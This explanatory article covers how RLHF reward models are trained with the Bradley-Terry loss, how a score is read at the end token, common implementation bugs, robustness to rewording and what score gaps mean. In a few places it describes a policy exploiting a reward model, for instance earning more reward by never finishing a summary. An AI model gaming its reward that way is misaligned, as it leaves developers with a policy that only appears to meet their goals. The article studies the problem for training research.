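# Reward model scores in RLHF: how they are computed, how they are used, and what they represent

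## What is a reward model, and what is it trained on?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a completion, the text a language model writes in reply, and returns a single number. People who train language models treat that number as a measure of how good the completion is. They need a reward model because no simple program can check for many of the qualities they want, such as a helpful tone or a faithful summary, and asking a person to judge every completion would cost far too much. Instead, they ask people to judge a limited number of completions, train the network on those judgments, and then use it to score new completions. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

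A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A prompt is the initial sequence, and a completion is the sequence of tokens then drawn one at a time from these probabilities. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens as they were drawn. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In RLHF, the policy π(y | x) is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over completions y for each prompt x.

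### The three stages of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known form of RLHF, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 was trained to imitate example answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. In the second, contractors ranked several completions for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. In the third, reinforcement learning, the policy wrote completions to 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each completion, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifted the policy's probabilities towards completions with high scores. A penalty kept the policy from straying too far from the first-stage model, which serves as the reference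 policy.

So human judgment enters the third stage only through the reward model, and everything depends on what the second stage put into it.

### What a preference record holds

The labelers in the second stage compare completions instead of grading them, for a practical reason. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers.

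A single record looks like this, with texts from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*:

- Prompt: a Reddit post in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle ride to the beach.
- Chosen completion: "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", followed by a request for tips.
- Rejected completion: "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", followed by two questions about what to bring and do.

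The first summary comes from a model that Stiennon's team trained with human feedback, and the second from the man who wrote the post. The paper doesn't report which one a labeler preferred, so the choice here is an assumption. A labeler might prefer the first because the second is misleading (the man had a girlfriend for three years but never went on a date with her), or just because the first sounds friendlier. The record includes neither the reason for the preference nor its strength.

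Some datasets record how strongly labelers preferred one response over the other. HelpSteer3, a public collection of 40,000 annotated pairs, grades each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). When Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it to train a reward model at NVIDIA for *Nemotron-Cascade*, they dropped the ties and used only which response was better in each remaining pair. This is the usual practice, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception, with a loss that required a wider score gap where labelers had a stronger preference, but Meta removed the extra term for Llama 3 because the improvements had shrunk.

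Rankings can also be split into pairs. A ranking of four completions gives 6 comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, since they share a prompt and each completion appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, so they put all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

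"Human preference" can be a loose description of the data. Some of the 82,000 pairs in the NVIDIA dataset came from language models. The team had a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic rewrite of the prompt, then used that answer as the rejected completion and an on-topic answer from a weaker model as the preferred one. Other datasets infer preferences from behaviour, for instance by treating the Reddit story with more votes as the better of two.

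### From choices to a loss

People disagree about such pairs. The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A model of their choices therefore has to return probabilities, and nearly all reward models take theirs from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a strength pᵢ greater than zero and sets

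P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. To let the numbers range over the whole line, write each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ). What remains is 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))), the logistic or sigmoid function σ of the difference. For two completions of one prompt, with the network's scores in place of the r's, the Bradley-Terry model reads

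P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

Training then follows by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. If the records are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each record then contributes the loss

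−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and training lowers the average of this over the dataset.

If a half-trained network gives the two summaries above scores of 1.5 (chosen) and 0.5 (rejected), the score gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is 0.368, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 1/1.368 = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, using the natural logarithm. If the labeler had picked the other summary, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.269 and the loss 1.313. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.693 whichever summary the labeler picked.

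As the gap increases, the loss falls at a rate equal to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.73 for the wrongly ordered one. The training step therefore adjusts the network most for pairs it has in the wrong order, and hardly at all for pairs it already separates widely in the right order. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have produced the same loss.

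### Pairs in training, single completions in use

The loss used to train the reward model compares two completions of the same prompt. In the third stage of RLHF, the same reward model, with no further training, scores a single completion. At NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues join the policy's answer to the question, feed both to the reward model, and use the number it returns as the reward. They call this number a proxy for the quality of the response.

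Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *RRC* that after training the model can be "naturally used as a scoring function". This is mechanically right, because the network already computed one number per completion during training (usually from its internal state at the last token), and only the loss subtracted one score from another. It is much less clear what a single score means. Stiennon and colleagues describe their reward model as predicting the log odds "that this summary is the better one". That description makes sense for a pair of summaries, where the difference between the scores gives the log odds, but not for a single summary with nothing to compare it to.

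There is a decent case for using a reward model to score single completions, even though it is trained only on comparisons between them. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each completion has a strength that doesn't depend on what it is compared with. If people's choices really follow that pattern, a network that fits them well has recovered those strengths for each prompt, apart from a constant that the comparisons can't determine, and higher scores do mark completions that people would choose more often. The meaning of a single score therefore depends on that assumption and on how well the network has learned people's choices, for completions that may look little like the ones in its training data.

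Training against a model of human choices is older than chatbots. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, fitted a reward function to their choices and trained on its output. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text. They had people pick the best of four continuations 5,000 times, fitted a reward model built on GPT-2, and then ran two million training episodes against it, so the scores outnumbered the human choices by hundreds to one. The method worked less well on summaries, where the policies mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. A year later Stiennon and colleagues used about 65,000 comparisons to produce a model whose summaries people preferred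 to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size trained without human feedback, the figure was 43%. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to a wide range of instructions, and labelers preferred its version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Scalar reward models among other sources of reward

A network that returns its score directly as a number is called a scalar reward model, and by 2026 it has two main competitors.

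Automatic checkers are the simpler option. If a program can verify a task's answer, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests, it can assign the reward without any preference data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that uses only automatic checkers for reinforcement learning, with a check for every prompt in the training set. The developers preferred to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

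For the remaining tasks, some developers use a generative judge, or generative reward model, which is a language model that writes a verdict. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gets a conversation and two candidate responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then gives each a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking. NVIDIA's developers chose it over a Bradley-Terry model because other groups had found that such judges generalize better and are harder for a policy to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses a generative judge, although its predecessor used a scalar model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models altogether and uses the policy itself as the judge, guided by rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria that a language model can assess one by one and combine into a single reward.

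It is unclear how much better the judges are as a source of reward. In their *RRC* experiments, Wang and colleagues started from the same small language model and trained one model of each kind on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred response of a pair, but most of that advantage vanished when the two models were used as rewards. They call the result preliminary. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a larger study of generative judges for creative writing, has a consistent result. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but judges that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Another language model decided which policy was better, and the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so something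 other than the reasoning could explain the result. Still, both studies make it hard to argue for a judge from its accuracy on pairs alone.

Even when a judge writes a verdict, its comparison still has to be converted into a number, because the training algorithm needs a reward for each completion. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the judge compares every response with a fixed reference response, and the reward is its confidence that the response would win. The developers trained the judge on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one derived above, so the method still uses the Bradley-Terry idea even though the judge replaces the scalar model.

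Scalar reward models are still used, usually for a limited part of the training. The first Nemotron-Cascade recipe, from December 2025, begins reinforcement learning with a stage that uses a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model. It uses checkers for mathematics and competitive programming, because including mathematical prompts in the first stage had lowered the policy's score on a competition benchmark by 2%. Amazon's recipe from September 2026, which Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rufus-Air*, uses a scalar model only in the last of eight stages, to give the policy as little time as possible to exploit it. Amazon's team collected no new preferences and trained no reward model for this stage, but used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available model from another group.

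## How does a prompt and a completion become one number?

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Developers who borrow one, as Amazon's team did, load the network's weights and a tokenizer, the program that turns text into the integers the network takes as input. One scoring call then goes like this:

```python
text = chat_template(prompt, completion)  # add markers that separate the turns
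ids  = tokenize(text)                     # text -> list of integers
ids  = ids + [END]                        # unless the template already added it
H    = transformer(ids)                   # one forward pass, one vector per position
h    = H[last_real_position]              # normally the position of END
r    = dot(w, h) + b                      # the score
```

The chat template is a fixed pattern of special markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's turn starts. Many templates also end the completion with a marker that serves as the end-of-sequence token. A model built for a single task can do without a chat template. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Stiennon's summarization experiments with open models. They formatted each Reddit post as subreddit, title, post and "TL;DR:", then added the summary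 and an end-of-sequence token.

Differences that a reader would hardly notice can change the tokens. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello world" becomes the integers 15496 and 995, but with a space in front it becomes 18435 and 995. This is why Huang and colleagues always put exactly one space between "TL;DR:" and the summary.

In the forward pass, the network turns each integer into a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. The vector at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. The top layer's output vector is the final hidden state, h. The forward pass generates no text.

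### Replacing the output layer

In an ordinary language model, the last layer multiplies h by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives one number per possible next token. With GPT-2's default settings, h has 768 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the matrix holds about 38.6 million weights. To make a reward model, developers replace this matrix with a single row w of 768 weights, often adding a constant b. This new layer is called the reward head. TRL's reward trainer, a widely used training tool, sets the number of outputs to one automatically.

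The layers below the head start with the weights of a language model, usually one that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Only the head starts with random weights. Huang and colleagues draw each entry of w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of h. If the entries of h are around 1 in size, w·h has a variance of about 1. The scores before training are therefore within a few points of zero and unrelated to quality.

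Training changes the head and the layers below it together. For a chosen and a rejected completion with final states h₁ and h₂, the score gap is

(w·h₁ + b) − (w·h₂ + b) = w·(h₁ − h₂).

The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so training with the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change it. Developers can set b to any value afterwards, and Huang's team chose one that gave the human-written summaries a mean score of zero. Each training step pushes w towards h₁ − h₂ and changes the lower layers so that chosen and rejected completions end up further apart along w.

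### Why only the last position counts

The forward pass produces a hidden state at every position, and nothing stops a programmer from applying w to all of them. Huang and colleagues did this for a summary written by a one-billion-parameter policy, using a reward model of the same size:

| Token | Be | en | with | GF | for | … | leave | me | alone | ? | end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
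| Output | −4.87 | −4.47 | −5.85 | −4.99 | −7.04 | … | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The score of this summary is 0.65, the output at its end token. The loss compared only the outputs at the two end tokens, so training gave no meaning to the earlier numbers in the row, including the −7.04 at "for". They are not evidence that the summary starts badly and recovers towards the end. Huang's team found almost entirely negative numbers before the end token in every completion they examined, across all their policies and reward models.

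The earlier positions still affect the score, because the state at the end token draws on all of them and training adjusts what they pass along. But the training loss doesn't include the values w would give at those positions. The end token is also the only position where the network has access to the whole completion, including the fact that it has ended.

Any special token would work, as long as training and scoring use the same one. Huang and colleagues cite Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, for the claim that OpenAI's newer GPT systems use a dedicated reward token. Other kinds of model are trained with a loss at many positions, so their intermediate outputs are meaningful. Lambert describes verifiers for school mathematics, which learn to predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which learn to score each step of a solution.

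### Completions that never end

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes up to a fixed number of tokens, and some completions reach the limit before producing an end token. Their last real token is then an ordinary word, where the reward model's output is untrained, like the −4.63 at "leave". Huang and colleagues call the reward of such a completion undefined.

The policy always samples 53 tokens, even if an end token comes up earlier. The program then cuts the text at the first end token and fills the rest with padding. If there is no end token, Huang's team overwrite the completion's score with a fixed −1, regardless of its content. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same, following a similar procedure from Ziegler and colleagues. The rule gives every completion a defined reward and pushes the policy to finish within the limit. The policies that Huang's team trained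 did learn to end their summaries.

A score of −1 penalizes an unfinished completion only if finished ones score higher. In one example, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave 2.87 to a summary from a policy trained with PPO, −1.66 to a human-written summary and −3.42 to one from the supervised model. A base model with no fine-tuning produced rambling text that never ended, which scored −6.72. Under the rule, that text would get −1, more than the human-written summary got. So a policy whose finished summaries mostly score below −1 would get a higher reward by never finishing. Setting the mean score of human-written summaries to zero beforehand makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out for a single prompt.

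Another option is to add an end token to the cut-off text and score that. The score is then read at an end token, as it was in training. But completions that break off mid-sentence are probably rare in most preference data, so the score would be an extrapolation.

### Errors that change the score without a warning

An incorrect scoring call usually still returns a number, and the number usually looks reasonable. Most of the mistakes below change the network's input or the position where the program reads the score.

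If a developer uses another model's template, or none, the tokenizer may break the unfamiliar markers into ordinary characters, and the network gets a kind of text it never saw in training. A milder error is a doubled start token, which occurs when the template and the tokenizer each add one. It shows up as two identical IDs at the start of the token list. Skywork removed the start token from the templates of two earlier reward models to prevent this. A wrong template is hard to detect from the scores alone, since they may all shift together, but it tends to lower accuracy on pairs where the better completion is known. The quickest test is to reproduce a published example. The code for one of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models includes two responses and their scores, 13.6875 and −9.1875. If running that example gives clearly different scores, the input differs somewhere.

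**Padding can be confused with the end token.** Programs score completions in batches and fill out the shorter ones to a common length with a padding token. Hugging Face's classification models read the score at the last token in each row that isn't padding. Many language models have no padding token, so TRL uses the end token instead. A real end token is then identical to padding, so the model skips it too and reads the score at the token before it. In the summary above, it would return the 0.24 at the question mark instead of 0.65.

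This does little harm if training and scoring share the setting, because then the loss trained that earlier position. The score still can't reflect whether the completion has ended, since the network hasn't reached the end token yet. The harm is greater when the two settings differ. At least one user has been confused about this, asking on Hugging Face's forum, in *When training Llama for sequence classification*, whether the "last token" should be an end token at all. Huang and colleagues warn of a second problem, which affects the policy. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so a policy trained with the end token as padding never learns to stop, and more of its completions reach the length limit.

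If no padding token is set, Hugging Face's code takes the last value in the row, which can be filler for a shorter completion. When it is, the same completion gets different scores alone and in a batch with longer ones. This comparison also catches a missing attention mask, the list that marks which tokens the network should ignore. Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* page warns that hidden states may be incorrect without the mask.

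**Left against right padding.** Some programs find the last token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one, which works when the padding is on the right but not when it is on the left. Suppose a row has three padding tokens followed by five real ones, with positions numbered from 0. The count gives position 4, which holds the second real token, but the last is at position 7. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* corrected this mistake in a Hugging Face model and described the results as "silently wrong logits". The example code in Lambert's textbook uses the same count, so it is also safe only with right padding. With left padding, the program reads the score too near the start of the text. If there is enough padding, it may not get past the prompt, and two completions of the same prompt then get identical or nearly identical scores.

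Padding on the left or the right makes little difference to the score, provided the program reads the correct position and masks the padding properly. Huang and colleagues compared the two because they needed left padding to generate text and right padding to train the reward model. In their 6.9-billion-parameter model, the mean difference in score was about −0.0005, while scores on the validation data had a standard deviation of about 1.9. Larger differences could cancel out in the mean, but nothing in their results suggests a problem.

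**Truncation.** When an input exceeds the reward model's maximum length, a tokenizer that cuts from the right removes the end of the completion, including the end token. The score then comes from a token in the middle of a sentence. If the prompt alone fills the limit, both completions in a comparison are cut entirely, and the gap between their scores is exactly zero. Cutting from the left keeps the end token but loses the start of the prompt, so the model may score an answer without its question. Huang's team avoided both problems by removing the post's last paragraph when a prompt went over 512 tokens and keeping the "TL;DR:" at the end.

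**Numerical precision.** Most large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/16 apart. Both of Skywork's example scores are multiples of 1/16, which is consistent with the head computing them in this format. Two completions whose scores would otherwise differ by less than 1/16 can get the same score. This has little effect on a predicted preference, since a gap of 1/16 means a probability of only 0.516 that the higher-scoring completion is preferred. Ties matter more when a program has to choose the best of many similar completions and several share the top score.

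If the same input gets two different scores on the same machine, the likely cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and should be disabled during scoring. If the scores change every time someone loads the model, the head is probably missing from the saved file, and the program is filling it with new random weights. This can happen with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. TRL's instructions for LoRA include listing the head among the parts to save.

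### How far rewording moves the score

Even a correct call can return quite different numbers for texts that mean the same thing. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, took pairs of completions from RewardBench, a standard test in which one completion of each pair is known to be better, and altered the text in 28 ways. Most of the changes should leave the ranking alone. They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones. The results for one scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, give an idea of the range (the figures are the share of pairs in which the better completion scored higher):

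| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of prompt and completion | 91% | 92% |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys in 30% of words | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped between the two solutions (mathematics only) | 95% | 73% |

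The drop in accuracy after paraphrasing somewhat overstates the model's error, because a paraphrase may change the meaning or remove a real difference in style that made one completion better. Swapping in look-alike letters changes neither the meaning nor the style. A person can't see the change, but the tokenizer turns a Cyrillic "e" into different integers from a Latin one, and the model's accuracy drops close to 50%, which is chance.

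In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, scores fell for the correct solutions and rose for the wrong ones. This suggests that the models had partly learned to prefer boxed answers, one of many style preferences they learn. Not all of them had, since InternLM2-20B-Reward's accuracy went from 94% to 95% after the swap.

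Rankings also understate how much the scores move. If a change lowers both completions of a pair by two points, the ranking and the accuracy stay the same. Wu and colleagues found changes that barely affected accuracy but shifted the raw scores a lot, and they warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable. The shift in raw scores matters more for a policy in training, because its reward comes from single scores.

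Training can reduce the problem. Wu's team trained a model on ratings instead of pairs and added a penalty for scoring a completion and its paraphrase differently, α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², where ỹ is a paraphrase of y and α sets the penalty's strength. On the harder chat pairs, the changes then lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7 points, down from 16.6, although the model had only seen paraphrases in training. But accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Still, when the team used the model to pick the best of 64 completions or to choose training examples, another language model preferred the results to those of the standard version in up to 59% of cases.

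### Scoring unfinished completions

Some methods need to score a completion before it is finished, for instance to drop a weak draft early and avoid generating the rest. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, defines the ideal score of a partial completion as the expected quality of the finished text if a given policy writes the rest. The ideal score therefore depends on the policy, so the same half-finished proof can deserve a much higher score if a strong model will finish it than if a weak one will.

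Standard reward models score partial responses poorly when their output is simply read partway through. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Given the first halves of two responses, the models scored the better response higher 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% at the final token. The scores also varied sharply between tokens. For the model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change from one token to the next was 9.18, or roughly three points per token. This is what one would expect if the loss was never applied at those intermediate positions, and it makes the paper's title a bit misleading for reward models trained the usual way.

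Other results look much more favourable to scoring partial responses. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and the score of the whole response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that the correlation between partial and final scores rises from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third, on 50 prompts with one reward model.

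These numbers don't really contradict Nikulkov's, because both correlations appear to pool responses to different prompts. If some prompts get high scores whatever the response, the partial and final scores will rise and fall together across prompts, even if the partial score doesn't distinguish between two responses to the same prompt. Nikulkov removed that effect by comparing responses to the same prompt, which is also the comparison needed to decide which draft to drop. Some of the responses in *InCo-DPO* were shorter than 100 tokens, so their "partial" score was just the final score. The reward model in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* is built on DeBERTa, a network in which every position can draw on the whole text, so its score isn't tied to the last position in the same way. It may also matter whether the program puts an end marker after the cut. If it does, the model scores a short finished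 text at a position it was trained on; otherwise it gives the untrained output that Nikulkov measured.

Developers who want usable partial scores can train for them. Nikulkov keeps the Bradley-Terry loss at the end token and adds a term for every earlier position k:

(r(x, y₀…ₖ) − r(x, y))².

Here y₀…ₖ is the response up to token k, and training treats the final score r(x, y) as a fixed target. Many responses in the data can begin similarly but receive different final scores, and the mean of those scores has the smallest average squared distance from them. So the term pulls each intermediate output towards the expected final score, given the text so far. A second term penalizes jumps in the output between neighbouring tokens.

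With both terms, accuracy on first halves rose from 51% to 85% for the Llama model and from 60% to 89% for the largest model, but by only five points for one of the smaller models. Accuracy at the final token changed by less than a point. In a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the retrained model's output dropped sharply at the wrong number, whereas the standard model's had been noise. The intermediate outputs are still approximate, and the output often jumps at the end token. Nikulkov considers the jump reasonable, because the response could still add a mistake or a correction until it ends.

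*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains a reward model on partial sequences, using a modified Bradley-Terry loss for both partial and complete responses. It drops training examples in which the partial and full scores disagree, and uses a larger reward model as a reference to keep the scores in line with human preferences. Process reward models score partial responses more directly. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), a marker follows each step of a solution, and the output at the marker estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far.

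Even a well-trained model's score for a partial draft is an average over possible continuations, so a draft with a low score may still lead to a good completion. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* calls a test for dropping drafts sound only if it never rejects a draft that could still succeed, and notes that learned reward models generally don't guarantee this. A program that drops drafts based on these scores will sometimes discard the one that would have turned out best.

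## What does the number mean?

A correct scoring call gives a finished completion a definite number, such as the 2.87 that Huang's 6.9-billion-parameter model gave to one summary. The loss used in training doesn't support reading that number like a mark on a test.

Take any function c that assigns a number to each prompt, and add it to the scores, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two completions of the same prompt, the new score gap is

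r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding an offset c(x) to every score for prompt x therefore leaves the loss on each record unchanged, whatever the dataset. The offset could be 5 for every question about cooking and −300 for every question about law. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

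A score has no meaning by itself. Two networks can fit the same preferences equally well and assign the same completion scores of 2.87 and −40. A real network's offsets depend on its initial weights and on the fact that all prompts share the same weights, but the comparisons don't determine them.

The gap does have a meaning. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap g, with p as the predicted probability that people prefer y₁, gives

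g = log(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference, so a score gap within one prompt is a predicted log-odds:

| Score gap | Predicted odds | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

Whether people really choose at these rates is an empirical question.

### Three summaries of one Reddit post

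The 2.87 belongs to a summary of a post by a 22-year-old who has been with a girlfriend for five years, has developed feelings for a friend, and wants the feelings to go away. Huang and colleagues print three finished summaries of it with their scores:

| Source of the summary | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with PPO | Five years with a girlfriend, feelings for someone else, "Completely lost" | 2.8743 |
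| Human | "long relationship; fell in love with an other person; admitted it" | −1.6587 |
| Supervised model | Feelings for a friend, with no mention of the girlfriend | −3.4151 |

The PPO summary scores 4.533 higher than the human one, which gives a predicted probability of 98.9% that a labeler prefers it. The human summary scores 1.756 higher than the supervised model's, which gives 85.3%. Adding score gaps multiplies the odds, so the predicted odds that a labeler prefers the PPO summary to the supervised model's are 93 to 1 times 5.8 to 1, or 539 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. This follows from the Bradley-Terry model and doesn't require any labeler to have compared those two summaries directly.

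If the scores were 12.87, 8.34 and 6.58 instead, all three probabilities would be the same. The human summary's negative score therefore doesn't mean that the summary is bad. It doesn't even show that the summary is worse than most human-written ones. Huang's team had set the average score of human-written summaries to zero, but that average covers many posts, and this post may have a low offset.

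For another post, about a mother's loud television, the human summary scored 1.3359 and the PPO summary 1.3313, which predicts that either is about equally likely to be preferred. The human summaries for the two posts are three points apart. That gap could come from the summaries or from the posts' offsets, and comparisons within each post can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What fixes the unit

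Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, but multiplying the scores does. Doubling every score, for example, would raise the predicted preference for the human summary over the supervised model's from 85.3% to 97.1%. If labelers actually choose the human summary about 85% of the time, the doubled scores fit their choices worse. Labelers' choices therefore determine the scale of the scores, given an assumption about why people don't always choose the same way.

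*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumption behind the Bradley-Terry formula. An annotator judges each completion's fixed utility r with some error b and picks the completion that looks better. The first completion wins when r₁ + b₁ > r₂ + b₂, or equivalently when r₁ − r₂ > b₂ − b₁. If the difference between the errors follows a standard logistic distribution, this happens with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

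"Standard" means that the distribution has a scale of 1, which sets the unit of the scores. If the true utilities are u and the errors have a scale of s, the first completion wins with probability σ((u₁ − u₂)/s), so training recovers u/s instead of u. A gap of 2 therefore reflects how consistently people choose one completion over the other, and it could come from a large difference in utility that people judge carelessly or a small one that they judge with care.

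The size of a score gap also depends on the choice of the logistic curve. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses normally distributed errors instead, so a choice rate of 88.1% corresponds to a gap of 1.18 rather than 2. This is mostly a change of unit, but the choice of curve also affects the relative sizes of gaps. Going from a choice rate of 99% to 99.9% increases the logistic gap by half (from 4.60 to 6.91) but the normal one by only a third (from 2.33 to 3.09). Sun and his co-authors attribute the preference for the logistic version to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

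### Why a gap is not an amount of quality

Suppose two answers are identical except that B has a typo. Everyone who compares them prefers A, and nobody cares much. If a share p of people prefer A, the average loss is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g),

and it is lowest at g = log(p/(1 − p)). That is 1.10 when 75% prefer A, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. At 100% there is no lowest point. The second term vanishes, and the first keeps falling as the gap widens: it is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The best-fitting gap for a typo is infinite.

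In practice the gap stays finite. Lambert notes that developers usually train for a single pass over the data, and all pairs share the same weights, so the network can't widen one pair's gap independently of the others. The size of the gap therefore partly reflects how long training ran. A few methods set a finite target instead. Zhao describes IPO, which trains a policy directly on preferences and aims for a fixed margin between the two completions, partly because the logistic loss can keep pushing them apart when people almost always agree.

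Strong preferences can also produce a fitted gap of zero, as happens when half of the labelers want a funny speech and the other half want a solemn one.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example in which people prefer one completion to a reference response 99% of the time and a second completion to the same reference 99.9% of the time. The two completions' Bradley-Terry rewards differ by 6.91 − 4.60 = 2.31. If the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between the completions. Yet with a KL penalty of weight 1, the optimal policy for these raw scores makes the ratio of the second completion's probability to the first's ten times what it was before training. Wang and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities".

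Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 2.31 also predicts that people who see the two completions side by side will choose the second 91% of the time. If they actually choose almost at random, the prediction is wrong. But even a correct prediction wouldn't make 2.31 a sensible measure of how much better the second completion is, because people could choose it 91% of the time while barely caring about the difference.

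Putting completions in the right order is enough for picking the best of several, but when training uses a KL penalty, the target policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. This limits an argument by Sun and colleagues, who argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best completion.

### Two loose descriptions of the score

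Only differences in reward model scores matter, as Lambert writes in his textbook, so a single score is not the probability that a completion is good. Earlier in the same chapter, he introduces reward models as networks that "output a probability of a certain input being 'of high quality'", but the Reddit scores include 2.87 and −1.66, which can't be probabilities. Applying the sigmoid function to the three Reddit scores gives 94.7%, 16.0% and 3.2%. Adding 10 to each score first, which doesn't affect the loss, puts all three results above 99.8%. The sigmoid of a single score is only the probability of beating another completion of the same prompt whose score is zero, and nobody knows what that completion would look like.

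Huang and colleagues write that the network learns to predict "the log probability that a completion would be preferred". A log probability can't be above zero, and a log probability of 2.87 would mean a probability of about 18. Changing "log probability" to "log-odds" fixes that problem but still doesn't specify what the completion is preferred to.

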